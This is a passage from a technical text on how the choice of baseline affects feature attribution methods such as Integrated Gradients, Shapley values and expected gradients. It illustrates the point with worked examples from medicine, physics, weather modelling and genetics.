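The models differ only below 35 °C. All of the hospital's patients have had temperatures between 35 and 41 °C, so no one could tell the models apart by comparing their outputs on real patients. For example, both return 5 for a patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a pulse of 100.

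| Baseline $(T, P)$ | Model | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Score of temperature | Score of pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | −44 | 49 | 39 | 10 |
| (0, 0) | B | −9 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| (37, 70) | A | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (37, 70) | B | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Each model is a sum of a temperature term and a pulse term, so IG and the baseline Shapley value both give each feature the change in its own term between the baseline and the input. With the zero baseline, temperature gets the larger score under model A and pulse gets the larger score under model B. This reversal comes entirely from how the models extrapolate to a patient at 0 °C. With the baseline (37, 70), the scores are the same under both models.

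The zero baseline is defensible if the purpose is to find out what the model would do with a broken thermometer, because A and B are different functions and a faithful attribution should then distinguish them. But a doctor who asks why this patient's score is high wants to know how the score depends on temperature and pulse among patients, and the models are identical in that respect. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, cite earlier research with a similar complaint that a model's response to an out-of-distribution input depends partly on its random initialisation, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect.

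A remote baseline is a problem even when there is only one model. Under model A with the zero baseline, a healthy patient at (37, 70) gets scores of 37 and 7, which are close to the sick patient's 39 and 10. The distance from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$, is so large that differences between patients hardly show. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, warn of this effect in IG, arguing that when the baseline is far from the data, the scores are just gradients scaled by the distance and are very similar for inputs of different classes.

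If the baseline is in-distribution, all models that give the same outputs on real inputs also have the same total to be explained. An attribution method may still divide that total among the features differently from model to model, because the inputs it builds between the baseline and the explained input can be unrealistic.

### Observed, typical, average and generated baselines

The simplest way to get an in-distribution baseline is to take a case from the data. Its feature values have occurred together, so the combination is known to be possible. But a single case has peculiarities, and any features it shares with the explained input receive no attribution, like the black parts of the killer whale against a black baseline. One remedy is to use many observed cases as baselines and average the scores.

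Another option is to use a typical case, such as the medoid, which is the observed case with the smallest total distance to all the others. Experts can also construct a typical case, like the patient at 37 °C with a pulse of 70, but someone then has to check that the combination is realistic.

People often use the mean of the data as a typical case, although it may not resemble any real case. If half the patients smoke and smoking is coded as 0 or 1, the mean patient has a value of 0.5, which no real patient has. If a hospital treats mostly newborns and people in their eighties, the mean patient is middle-aged. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training image classifiers, is a uniform grey image.

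A generative model can instead edit the input being explained to make a baseline that differs from it only in the aspect of interest. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) do this for chest X-rays and brain scans with a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes two lists of numbers, one for the anatomy and one for signs of disease. During training, the classifier being explained checks whether each generated image shows the requested class. To explain a scan, they search for the two lists that best reproduce it and then set the disease list to zero. The result is a disease-free version of the scan, which they use as the baseline for a variant of IG.

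The quality of such a baseline is limited by the generator. Dravid and colleagues had about 15,000 X-rays but only about 2,000 brain scans, and the generated brain scans were much less faithful than the generated X-rays. Unusual images, such as heavily zoomed-in ones, came out badly in both sets. The method also scores the generator's reproduction of the scan instead of the scan itself, so when the reproduction is poor, the scores apply to a different image.

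The classifier was right about 75% of real X-rays, but it agreed with the requested class for 93.7% of generated ones, because it was used to train the generator. Dravid and colleagues see this as a sign that the generator has captured what the classifier learned, but it also suggests that the generated X-rays are not representative of real ones. A "disease-free" X-ray here is one without anything this classifier associates with disease, and a radiologist might not recognise it as healthy.

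On the brain scans, the new method gave a non-zero score to about a fifth as many pixels as IG with a black baseline. Dravid and colleagues count this as better localisation, but the choice of baseline alone could explain much of the reduction. The edited scan is almost the same as the original in most places, so $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero there, whereas a black image differs from the scan at every pixel that isn't black.

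Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, generated baselines without access to the classifier's gradients. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image by removing noise in steps. To make a baseline, they shifted these numbers in a suitable direction until the classifier's output was about 0, for example until a smiling face no longer smiled. A direction derived from a single photograph reversed the decision for 97.5% of faces. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 91.4% for lung opacity to 74.7% for lung lesions, so the edit produced no baseline of the other class for about a quarter of the lesion images. In one example, removing a smile also slightly altered a hair clip and the eyes, though these changes received almost no attribution.

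### Checking whether a baseline is in-distribution

A quick check is to compare each feature of the baseline with its range in the data. The patient at (0, 0) fails this check. A baseline that passes can still be out of distribution, because values that are common separately may never occur together, such as a temperature of 41 °C and a pulse of 45.

Measuring the distance to the nearest data takes combinations into account. After putting the features on a common scale, compute

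$$d(x') = \min_j \big\| x' - x^{(j)} \big\|,$$

where $x^{(j)}$ runs over the training cases. Then do the same for real cases that were not in the training set. If the baseline is farther from the training data than, say, 99% of these real cases, it is an outlier.

Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so Picard and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest neighbour in the features that the network computes. They used this distance to assess the fill-ins, such as noise or a constant colour, that researchers use to blank out parts of an image when testing attributions, but the same check works for a whole baseline image. It detects inputs that are unusual for this network, which is what matters for extrapolation. It can miss an image that looks absurd to a person but produces ordinary features in the network.

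A distance check can also fail to flag the mean as unusual. Suppose $n$ features vary independently, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two random cases averages $2n$, but the squared distance from the mean to a random case averages only $n$. When there are many features, these distances vary little, so the mean is closer to the real cases than they are to one another, even though none of them looks like it. A distance far below the usual range should therefore be as suspicious as one far above it.

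Another way to check a baseline $x'$ is to train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the outputs at $x'$. If the copies agree on real cases but disagree at $x'$, the data don't determine $f(x')$. Agreement at $x'$ is weaker evidence that the data determine it, because copies with the same architecture may all extrapolate in the same way.

### Training the model on the baseline

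One can also keep an unreal baseline and add it to the training data. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, did this with networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Their baseline was a blank molecule, in which every feature of every atom and pair of atoms is zero, and they wanted the networks to give it a binding probability of 0.5. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the blank with the label "binds" and 33 copies with the label "doesn't bind". If a network gives the blank a probability $p$, its average loss on these copies, with the usual loss function, is

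$$-\tfrac12 \log p - \tfrac12 \log (1 - p),$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac12$. The networks learned to output 0.5 for the blank and still classified new molecules almost perfectly.

McCloskey and colleagues had made up the binding rules themselves, so they could use the resulting scores to see when a network gave credit to the wrong atoms. One molecule satisfied its rule and got a probability of 0.97, but some of the credit went to irrelevant atoms. When they changed those atoms slightly, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability fell to 0.20. The experiment included no other baseline, so we can't tell from it how much the training on blanks helped.

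This approach makes the data determine $f(x')$, but it can't explain an existing model without retraining it, and two thirds of the examples in each batch were blanks. It also fixes only the total of the scores, not how that total is divided among the features. Suppose the hospital adds a blank patient at (0, 0) with a target output of 0, and the new model is still a sum of a temperature term and a pulse term. At the blank, the temperature term can be any number $a$ as long as the pulse term is $-a$. The sick patient's scores are then $2 - a$ and $3 + a$. They are 2 and 3 if $a = 0$, or 4 and 1 if $a = -2$, and nothing in the data favours either pair.

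### Neutral baselines

Taking the baseline from the data conflicts with some of the original advice on IG. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up $f(x)$ itself and the reader can ignore the baseline. They also wanted it to convey "a complete absence of signal", because a near-zero output is not enough. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", but if that image is used as the baseline, traces of the changes can show up in the attribution. A black image avoids this problem and, in their view, signifies the absence of objects.

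Real cases can easily have a near-zero output. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, almost any photograph of something else has a near-zero probability of being a killer whale, and the hospital's models give the healthy patient at (37, 70) exactly 0. But a near-zero output doesn't always make a baseline neutral. If there are only two classes, a probability near 0 for one is a confident prediction of the other, which is why McCloskey and colleagues aimed for 0.5. The edited faces of Sobieski and Biecek, with an output of about 0 for smiling, are realistic but not neutral.

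It is harder for a baseline to be both realistic and free of signal, because every real case carries information. A normal temperature is evidence of health, and a photograph without a whale shows something else. Bardhan and colleagues point out that this changes how the result has to be worded. If the baseline contained no information, one could say that the information in certain features makes the input look more like its class. With a real baseline, one can say this only relative to the baseline.

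The usual blank images don't reliably support the stronger conclusion either. Picard and colleagues gave a classifier images made up entirely of one fill-in, and for most fill-ins it confidently predicted some class. When they filled in only parts of images, the fill-ins that removed more information pushed the images further from the data, and none did well on both counts. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) makes a similar criticism of uniform noise, which is as foreign to the network as a black image. It suggests that there may be no single baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. This is a good reason to let the baseline vary from input to input.

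Another approach is to define neutrality by the model's output. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a baseline that maximizes the entropy of the output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The entropy is greatest when all classes are equally likely. *FRInGe* (2026) also starts from the output, defining its reference point as a distribution over the classes to avoid picking an input by a rule of thumb. Picard and colleagues generate an image that makes all the features in the network's second-to-last layer zero, and they report a better trade-off than with existing fill-ins. However, equal probabilities don't guarantee a realistic input, since tiny changes to a photograph could produce them, as in the microscope example.

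For a two-class classifier, Morasso and colleagues look for a baseline that is on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, inside the data distribution, and as close as possible to the input being explained. Their algorithm finds boundary points by starting at an input and stepping towards a randomly chosen example of whichever class currently has the lower probability. The steps get shorter as the probability approaches 0.5. On synthetic datasets, the points the algorithm found were consistent with the boundaries located by two established methods.

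A good classifier has few real cases near its boundary. If its probabilities are accurate, it misclassifies at least 40% of the cases to which it gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Morasso and colleagues' classifiers had an accuracy of about 97.9% on three of their four datasets. If their probabilities were accurate, at most about 5% of the cases (2.1% divided by 0.4) could lie in that range. A path from one class towards the other may therefore cross the boundary where there are hardly any data.

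More than one baseline can be both neutral and realistic. Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm whenever the output is above 0. The healthy patient at (37, 70) is on this boundary, and relative to that baseline the sick patient's scores are 2 for temperature and 3 for pulse. A patient at 35 °C with a pulse of 90 is also on the boundary, and using that patient as the baseline gives scores of 4 and 1. Within the range of the data, this is the boundary point closest to the sick patient, so the rule would select it, although a chilled patient with a fast pulse is an odd baseline. If we measure pulse in tens of beats instead, the closest point moves to 36.5 °C and a pulse of 75, and the scores become 2.5 each.

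Another drawback of the closest boundary point is that it gives every input to a linear classifier the same attribution shares. The line from the input to that point runs parallel to the weight vector, so feature $i$, with weight $w_i$, always gets $w_i^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$ of the total. The shares depend only on the classifier, so they show nothing about the particular input. Morasso and colleagues consider it an advantage that their baseline makes the scores positive, but this also prevents features that count against the predicted class from getting negative scores.

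### Arguments for baselines outside the data

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for text networks in which the vector representing each word is set to zero, although no real word has this vector. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. If this is true of a particular network, the zero vector may be close to the vectors of real words, and measuring the distances can confirm this. Even then, a text made up only of such words would be unusual.

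Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, hold that the user may choose any input "within a reasonable range" as the baseline and should ignore the model's output for that input when choosing. They compare the baseline to the stationary road against which we measure a car's speed. For images, they consider black the most natural choice because pixel values start from zero.

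Cui and Fan also reject the advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and outputs a box and a class score for each one. DETR produces both even for a black image, and it is almost impossible to find an input for which all of these outputs are zero. Cui and Fan suggest that the advice seemed workable only because classifiers convert their scores into probabilities, which pushes most classes towards zero. In their view, attributions should explain the difference from the baseline's output, whatever that output is.

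They are right that the baseline's output doesn't generally have to be near zero. But they judge attributions by how closely the scores add up to that difference. IG can pass this test with any baseline, so the test can't show whether black is a good choice. DETR was trained on photographs, which don't determine where it should put a box on a black image. Another detector could find the same objects in every photograph but put that box somewhere else, just as the hospital's two models give different outputs for a patient at 0 °C. The attribution for the edge of a real box would then differ between the two detectors, even though they work equally well on photographs. A road is a useful reference for speed because we know the road's own speed, whereas the output for an unrealistic baseline can differ between models that give the same outputs on real data.

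## Giving the baseline a physical meaning

With an in-distribution baseline, the data determine the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, but someone still has to interpret it. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient's pulse adds 3 to a risk score compared with patient 4,127, a real case from the training data. The doctor can't make sense of that comparison without patient 4,127's chart. A comparison with a healthy adult at rest is useful immediately, because the doctor knows what such a person is like. This is the main argument for Bardhan and colleagues' second requirement, that a baseline should be physically intuitive. Every attribution score is relative to $x'$, so a reader can use it only if $x'$ describes a state they understand.

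### What zero stands for

Bardhan and colleagues object to the common practice of setting every feature of the baseline to zero. They argue that in particle physics some features can't be zero, a zero can carry information, and the zero vector generally doesn't correspond to a physical object. Each collision in their data contains a lepton (such as an electron) with high momentum and several jets, which are sprays of particles. The features include the momenta of these objects, the masses of the jets and the distances between the objects' directions. If all of these are zero, the jets have no mass, nothing has any momentum across the beam, and all the objects travel in the same direction. Such an event could not have passed the selection for the dataset, so a zero baseline doesn't represent any collision a physicist could picture.

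A zero input can carry information. For example, physicists describe a particle's direction around the beam by an angle between −180° and 180°, where 0° is one direction among many. Suppose a model returns the cosine of this angle and a particle leaves at 90°. The model outputs 0 for the particle and 1 for the zero baseline, so the angle scores −1. If we instead measure angles from an axis 90° further round and rewrite the model to match, the same particle is at 0° and its angle scores 0.

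The blood sugar example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* concerned a patient whose level was zero, but a zero baseline also misleads for patients with normal levels. Suppose a model adds 10 to the risk when blood sugar is zero, because very low blood sugar is dangerous, and adds nothing when it is normal. Blood sugar then scores −10 for every patient with a normal level. It may look like the strongest protection each of them has, although the score only means that their blood sugar isn't dangerously low.

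An all-zeros baseline is sensible when zero has a physical meaning in the data. In images of white handwritten digits on a black background, zero is the background value, so the baseline is an image with no digit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the attribution method DeepLIFT, uses zeros for digits for this reason. It also says that choosing a good baseline takes knowledge of the field, and uses other baselines for DNA.

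### Units, codes and scaling

Even a meaningful zero depends on how the modeller writes down the input. Take $f = 0.5\,T$, where $T$ is a temperature in degrees Celsius, and explain the output of 10 on a day at 20 °C. As with Gradient×Input and its implicit zero, the score changes if we rewrite the model for another scale and leave the baseline at zero:

| Scale of the input | What zero means | Score of temperature |
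|---|---|---|
| Celsius | Freezing point of water | 10 |
| Fahrenheit | −17.8 °C | 18.9 |
| Kelvin | Absolute zero, −273.15 °C | 146.6 |
| Standardised, with a mean of 12 °C | An average day in the data | 4 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a minimum of −10 °C | The coldest day in the data | 15 |

The weather and the prediction are the same in every row. Standardising a feature means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero is the mean of the training data. If the modeller standardises with data from a hotter city, where the mean is 25 °C, the score becomes −2.5. The day now counts as cool, although the model's output at each temperature is unchanged.

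Categorical features have the same problem, because someone has to choose which category is coded as 0. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender scores 0 against an all-zeros baseline, which suggests that being male makes no difference. If men are coded as 1, the same man's gender scores −10, although the model is equivalent. Using the feature means as the baseline removes this dependence on the coding. With equal numbers of men and women, his gender scores −5 under both codings, but he is now being compared with someone who is half male and half female.

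Some input encodings have no natural zero. Spiking neural networks process timed pulses, called spikes, instead of ordinary numbers. One way to give them an image is to let each pixel's brightness set the time of its spike, so that a black pixel becomes a spike at the earliest possible time. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* therefore uses an encoded black image as the baseline for these inputs. For input from a camera that sends spikes only when it detects movement, the paper uses "no spike" as the baseline, because the absence of a spike there means missing information.

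### Averages that break physical laws

The mean looks like a safe replacement for zero, since everyone knows what "average" means. But besides being unlike any real case, as the half-smoking patient was, an average can break a physical law. Consider two objects described by mass, acceleration and force:

- The first has a mass of 1, an acceleration of 3 and a force of 3.
- The second has a mass of 3, an acceleration of 1 and a force of 3.

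Both obey force = mass × acceleration. Their average is $(2, 2, 3)$, which doesn't, because $2 \times 2 = 4$. In general,

$$\overline{m a} = \bar m\,\bar a + \mathrm{Cov}(m, a),$$

where the bars denote averages and the covariance measures how mass and acceleration vary together. In this example it is −1, because the heavier object accelerates less. The average state obeys the law only when the covariance is zero.

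The violation can change a model's output. A model that returns the force and one that returns mass times acceleration agree on every real object, but at $(2, 2, 3)$ the first returns 3 and the second returns 4. No object can have these average values, so "compared with the average" can't mean compared with an actual object.

Laws that only add quantities don't have this problem. If every household's spending is the sum of its rent, food and other costs, then average spending is the sum of the averages of those costs. For laws with products or powers, one remedy is to average the quantities that can vary freely and compute the rest from them. Here that gives a mass of 2, an acceleration of 2 and a force of 4. This requires knowing the law, and in a system as complicated as the atmosphere it is easier to pick an observed state.

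### Moving the baseline in the Lorenz-63 system

The Lorenz-63 system is small enough to show what the zero state and the mean state describe. It began as a simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Higgs and colleagues use the standard equations

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z .$$

At $(0, 0, 0)$ all three rates of change are zero, so the system does not change. This is a well-defined physical state in which the fluid is still and heat passes through without the fluid overturning. It is also unstable, since almost any disturbance sets the fluid moving, and the chaotic system never reaches it.

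Standardising the variables places zero at the mean, but Higgs and colleagues warn that the mean may not be a realisable state either. The system moves between two lobes that mirror each other in $x$ and $y$, so in the long run $x$ and $y$ both average zero, while $z$ averages about 23.5. But if $x$ and $y$ are exactly zero, their rates of change are also zero, so they stay at zero while $z$ decays. A chaotic trajectory can't pass through such a state, because it could never return to the lobes.

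Higgs and colleagues then changed the baseline for the same forecasting network. For each starting state, they measured each variable's importance by summing the absolute values of its scores over the three forecast outputs. With IG and the mean as baseline, importance was roughly symmetric between the two lobes, and all three variables seemed unimportant near the centre. When they used an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline instead, the symmetry disappeared. Importance fell almost to zero for states near the new baseline and grew towards the centre and the right lobe, where the distance $x_i - x'_i$ is largest.

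They also computed Shapley values using real states close to each starting state as its baselines. The result resembled the plain gradient, with $x$ and $y$ important in the middle, where a small push can send the system to the other lobe. With the mean as baseline, Shapley values and IG had given similar maps, so the change comes mainly from the baseline.

Each map is correct for its own baseline, but a reader who sees only that $x$ is "important" can't tell whether the network is sensitive to $x$ or $x$ is merely far from its baseline value.

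### Weather and genetics

For real weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest the average for the time of year (the climatology), a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Each suits a different reader. Someone asking why a forecast is warmer than usual can use climatology, while someone asking why one run produces a storm and another doesn't can use a second ensemble member.

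With a climatological baseline, the choice of average can change the sign of a score. Suppose the temperature model above gets a January day at 5 °C in a place where the normal for the date is 2 °C and the yearly mean is 12 °C. Temperature scores +1.5 against the normal for the date and −3.5 against the yearly mean. Most people who hear "compared with average" in January will think of the normal for the date. An average map is smoother than any day's weather because averaging blurs individual storms together. Forecasters still understand it well, since they routinely describe the weather by its departure from normal. A second ensemble member is the better choice if the baseline also has to be a possible state of the atmosphere.

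In genetics, networks usually receive DNA as four numbers per position, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. The base that is present gets a 1 and the others get 0. An all-zeros baseline therefore represents a strand with no bases, which isn't a DNA molecule. *Genome-wide nucleotide-resolution model of single-strand break site reveals species evolutionary hierarchy* (2022) instead sets every position to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the approximate frequencies of the four bases in human DNA. These values have a biological meaning, but the baseline still doesn't describe a real strand, because each position in a real strand holds exactly one base.

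A common alternative is to shuffle the sequence being explained. *UniChrom* uses a shuffle that keeps the frequency of each pair of neighbouring bases but breaks up motifs, the short patterns that regulate genes. The scores then show what the arrangement of the bases contributes beyond their overall composition. A laboratory could make any of the shuffled strands, so each baseline is a possible molecule, even if no organism carries it.

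When an input has masked stretches without any bases, *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* shuffles only the parts between them, so the baselines keep the layout of real inputs. The masked stretches score zero because they are the same in the input and the baseline.

Researchers sometimes use different baselines for different attribution methods in the same study. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses ten shuffled sequences as baselines for a method based on DeepLIFT but all zeros for IG. If the two methods score a nucleotide differently, the baselines may be the reason.

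A baseline can also suit one type of input and fail for another. In *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation*, Dixon-Luinenburg, Bajwa and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes a DNA sequence and its methylation as inputs, and they calculated scores for each input separately. Methylation is a chemical mark that cells attach mostly where a C precedes a G. Shuffled DNA could serve as a baseline for the sequence, but shuffling moves the sites that can carry the mark, so it doesn't supply a baseline methylation level. An analyst would have to choose one, such as the high level that often accompanies silenced DNA. The methylation scores could then be read biologically, as the effect of moving away from the silenced state.

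Other geneticists use a population or a class as the baseline. *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020) uses the average frequency of each genetic variant. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, so nobody matches this baseline exactly, but it fits the question of how someone differs from the population. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) study exons, the pieces of a gene that a cell joins into a finished RNA message. They reject a baseline of zero because an exon of length 0 has no biological meaning. To find out what makes the brain's hippocampus include some exons at different rates from other tissues, they take their baselines from exons that every tissue always includes. They also consider a baseline that requires no biological knowledge, made by decoding a vector of zeros with a network that compresses the data. This avoids the zero-length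 exon, but the baseline isn't tied to any biological class, so comparing with it can't show what separates one class from another.

### Heart and brain recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. A normal beat has a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a broader T wave. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) rejects the all-zeros baseline because no physiological condition produces it. The closest match is the flat line of a stopped heart, which is itself informative. The paper's preprocessing also rescales the recordings to run from 0 to 1, so a zero would represent the lowest voltage. The all-zeros baseline is still used, for example in *CardioLoom* (2026), a network for diagnosing heart disease.

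Getnet and colleagues instead used an ECG recorded while sitting as the baseline, because cardiologists judge an ECG by how it differs from a normal or resting one. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and trained a network that recognised the activity from the ECG alone with 98.5% accuracy.

A resting ECG is not enough by itself, because attribution compares the two recordings moment by moment. If the baseline starts half a beat late, its spike lines up with a quiet part of the other recording, and the scores reflect the poor timing. Getnet and colleagues therefore slide the baseline along by up to one beat and keep the shift $s$ that gives the best match:

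$$s = \arg\max_{p} \left| \sum_k t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P} \right|,$$

where $t$ is the recording to explain, $b$ the baseline and $P$ the length of one resting beat. The match can't be perfect when the heart speeds up, since a shift that aligns one beat leaves later beats out of step.

Getnet and colleagues divided each beat into four equal parts and found that the parts around the T and P waves almost always scored highest, while the spike scored low for nearly every activity. This is plausible, because exercise changes the two waves more than the spike, but it is partly a result of the resting baseline. Where exercise changes the signal little, $x_i - x'_i$ is small. Against a flat line, the tall spike would have the largest difference. They report no such comparison, so it isn't known how much the ranking would change. They grant that a zero baseline can be an absolute reference for all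 inputs, which is an advantage when comparing patients because resting ECGs differ from person to person.

Brain recordings also lack an obvious resting value. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, note that activity in a resting brain is rarely flat at zero, and they draw their baselines from the recorded data. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared a zero baseline with another one for a network that detects depression from 19 channels of electrical activity on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The ranking of the channels was largely the same under both baselines.

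This is weak evidence that the choice of baseline doesn't matter. The paper's methods section describes the second baseline as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but its results section describes baselines specific to each subject. If it was noise, the agreement is not surprising, because the recordings were standardised and the noise therefore varied around zero, which is the other baseline. The ranking also comes from averages over time, people and models, which can hide large differences between individual explanations.

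### Zero against real collisions

Bardhan and colleagues tested this more directly. They simulated about a million collisions, some producing a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks and the rest coming from ten known processes that leave similar traces, called the background. They trained a classifier to separate the two groups, then explained its outputs for 5,000 heavy-quark collisions using two baselines: a zero vector and a set of 200 background collisions. They then ranked the features by their average scores and trained new classifiers on only the top $k$.

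Up to about $k = 15$, the features chosen with background baselines gave better accuracy and a better chance of detecting the new particles. Beyond that, the rankings performed about equally well because about 12 features were enough for the task. Total momentum across the beam, which is much higher in collisions with heavy quarks, ranked first with every baseline. Lepton momentum and missing energy should also be high in these collisions, but they were not among the top features with the zero baseline.

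With background baselines that weighted all ten processes equally, jet masses ranked among the top five features, as they did with the zero baseline, even though they barely separate the two kinds of collision. They ranked much lower when each process was weighted by how often it occurs. This makes physical sense because no experiment would record the ten processes in equal numbers, although every baseline was a plausible collision. The effect on the new classifiers was small, however.

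We can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from physical meaning, because the background collisions were also in-distribution, there were 200 of them instead of one, and they belonged to the class the classifier had to separate from the heavy quarks. Good results from a new classifier show that the chosen features are useful, but not necessarily that the original classifier relied on them.

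### Meaning without realism, and the reverse

To see the two requirements come apart, compare four baselines from this section's fields:

| Baseline | In-distribution? | Physically meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Resting ECG, aligned with the beat | Yes | Yes |
| ECG from a wearable device with swapped electrodes | Yes, if such errors are common in the data | No |
| Still fluid in the Lorenz-63 system | No | Yes |
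| Mass 2, acceleration 2, force 3 | No | No |

Unlike other out-of-distribution baselines, the still fluid has a known correct output, because a fluid at rest in this system stays at rest. The training data don't determine the network's output there, but an analyst can run the network on $(0, 0, 0)$ and check whether it forecasts $(0, 0, 0)$. If it does, the scores at least add up to the right total. Otherwise, the size of the error shows how far extrapolation has distorted that total.

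The ECG with swapped electrodes is harder to catch, because only someone who knows what a correct recording looks like can reject it. It would pass a distance check, and retrained copies of the network might agree on its output. But it doesn't show any state of a heart, and a cardiologist who took it for a normal resting ECG would misread every score.

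## Averaging over many baselines

A real and well-understood case can still make a poor baseline on its own. Suppose a physicist explains a heavy-quark collision against one background collision that happens to have a high total momentum. Bardhan and colleagues point out that total momentum then gets a low score, however much the classifier relies on it. It might get a high score against a different background collision. Random images have the same weakness at individual pixels. Some pixels will nearly match the explained input by chance, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that these get almost no credit.

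Whether the peculiarities of a single baseline are a problem depends on the question. When a doctor wants to compare this month's scan with last month's, last month's scan is the only relevant baseline, and its peculiarities are part of the comparison. But when a rejected applicant asks how they differ from accepted applicants as a group, any one accepted applicant is an arbitrary choice of baseline. The usual remedy is to compute the scores against many members of the group and average them.

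### Expected gradients

For IG, this average has a name. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call it expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

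Here $D$ is the baseline distribution and $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The second form follows from the first because integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is the same as averaging over $\alpha$. It also suggests a way to estimate the scores:

- Draw a baseline from $D$, usually a random training case, and draw a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
- Compute the gradient at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the explained input, and multiply each partial derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
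- Repeat with new draws and average the results.

A single draw can be far off. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, drawing the baseline $(1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ gives the point $(1.2, -0.4)$ and scores of −0.4 and 3.6. The exact IG scores for this baseline are 0.5 and 4.5.

It may seem wasteful to visit each line at only one point, but with random points this is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose we draw $B$ baselines and $m$ random points on each line, at a cost of $Bm$ gradients. The variance of a feature's estimated score is

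$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Bm},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the exact IG score between baselines and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance along a line. If $Bm$ is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest when every gradient gets its own baseline. The drawback is that one gradient is a poor estimate of the IG score for its baseline, so the individual comparisons are lost and only their average is usable.

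Erion and colleagues wanted a method that took little compute because they calculated attributions at every training step, to penalise networks for relying on features in undesirable ways. One draw per example was enough for training, since the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a finished network requires more draws. They used 100 for small images, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 for photographs.

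Completeness carries over in an averaged form. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state it as

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big].$$

The scores now account for the difference from an average output, which may not be the output for any actual case. The equation can also be used to check the sampling, but the check is weak because errors in different features can cancel in the total. For the same number of gradients, the total converges more slowly than for IG with one baseline.

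Some evidence suggests that averaging improves attribution scores. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data with correlated features, and expected gradients did better on 17. They report a p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, but this assumes the benchmarks are independent, and many are variations on one test. Most margins were also small, such as 3.73 against 3.67.

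### The average baseline is a different comparison

Averaging the baselines first and running the method once would be much cheaper, but in general it gives different scores. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ again, with two baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average of the two attributions | −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
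| Average baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both baselines have an output of −1, but their average has an output of 0, so the attributions also sum to different totals. For this function, averaging the attributions instead of the baselines adds $-\tfrac12 \mathrm{Cov}(x'_1, x'_2)$ to each score. The covariance is −1 here, because $x'_1$ is high when $x'_2$ is low, so each score rises by 0.5. Covariance also made the average of two objects violate force = mass × acceleration.

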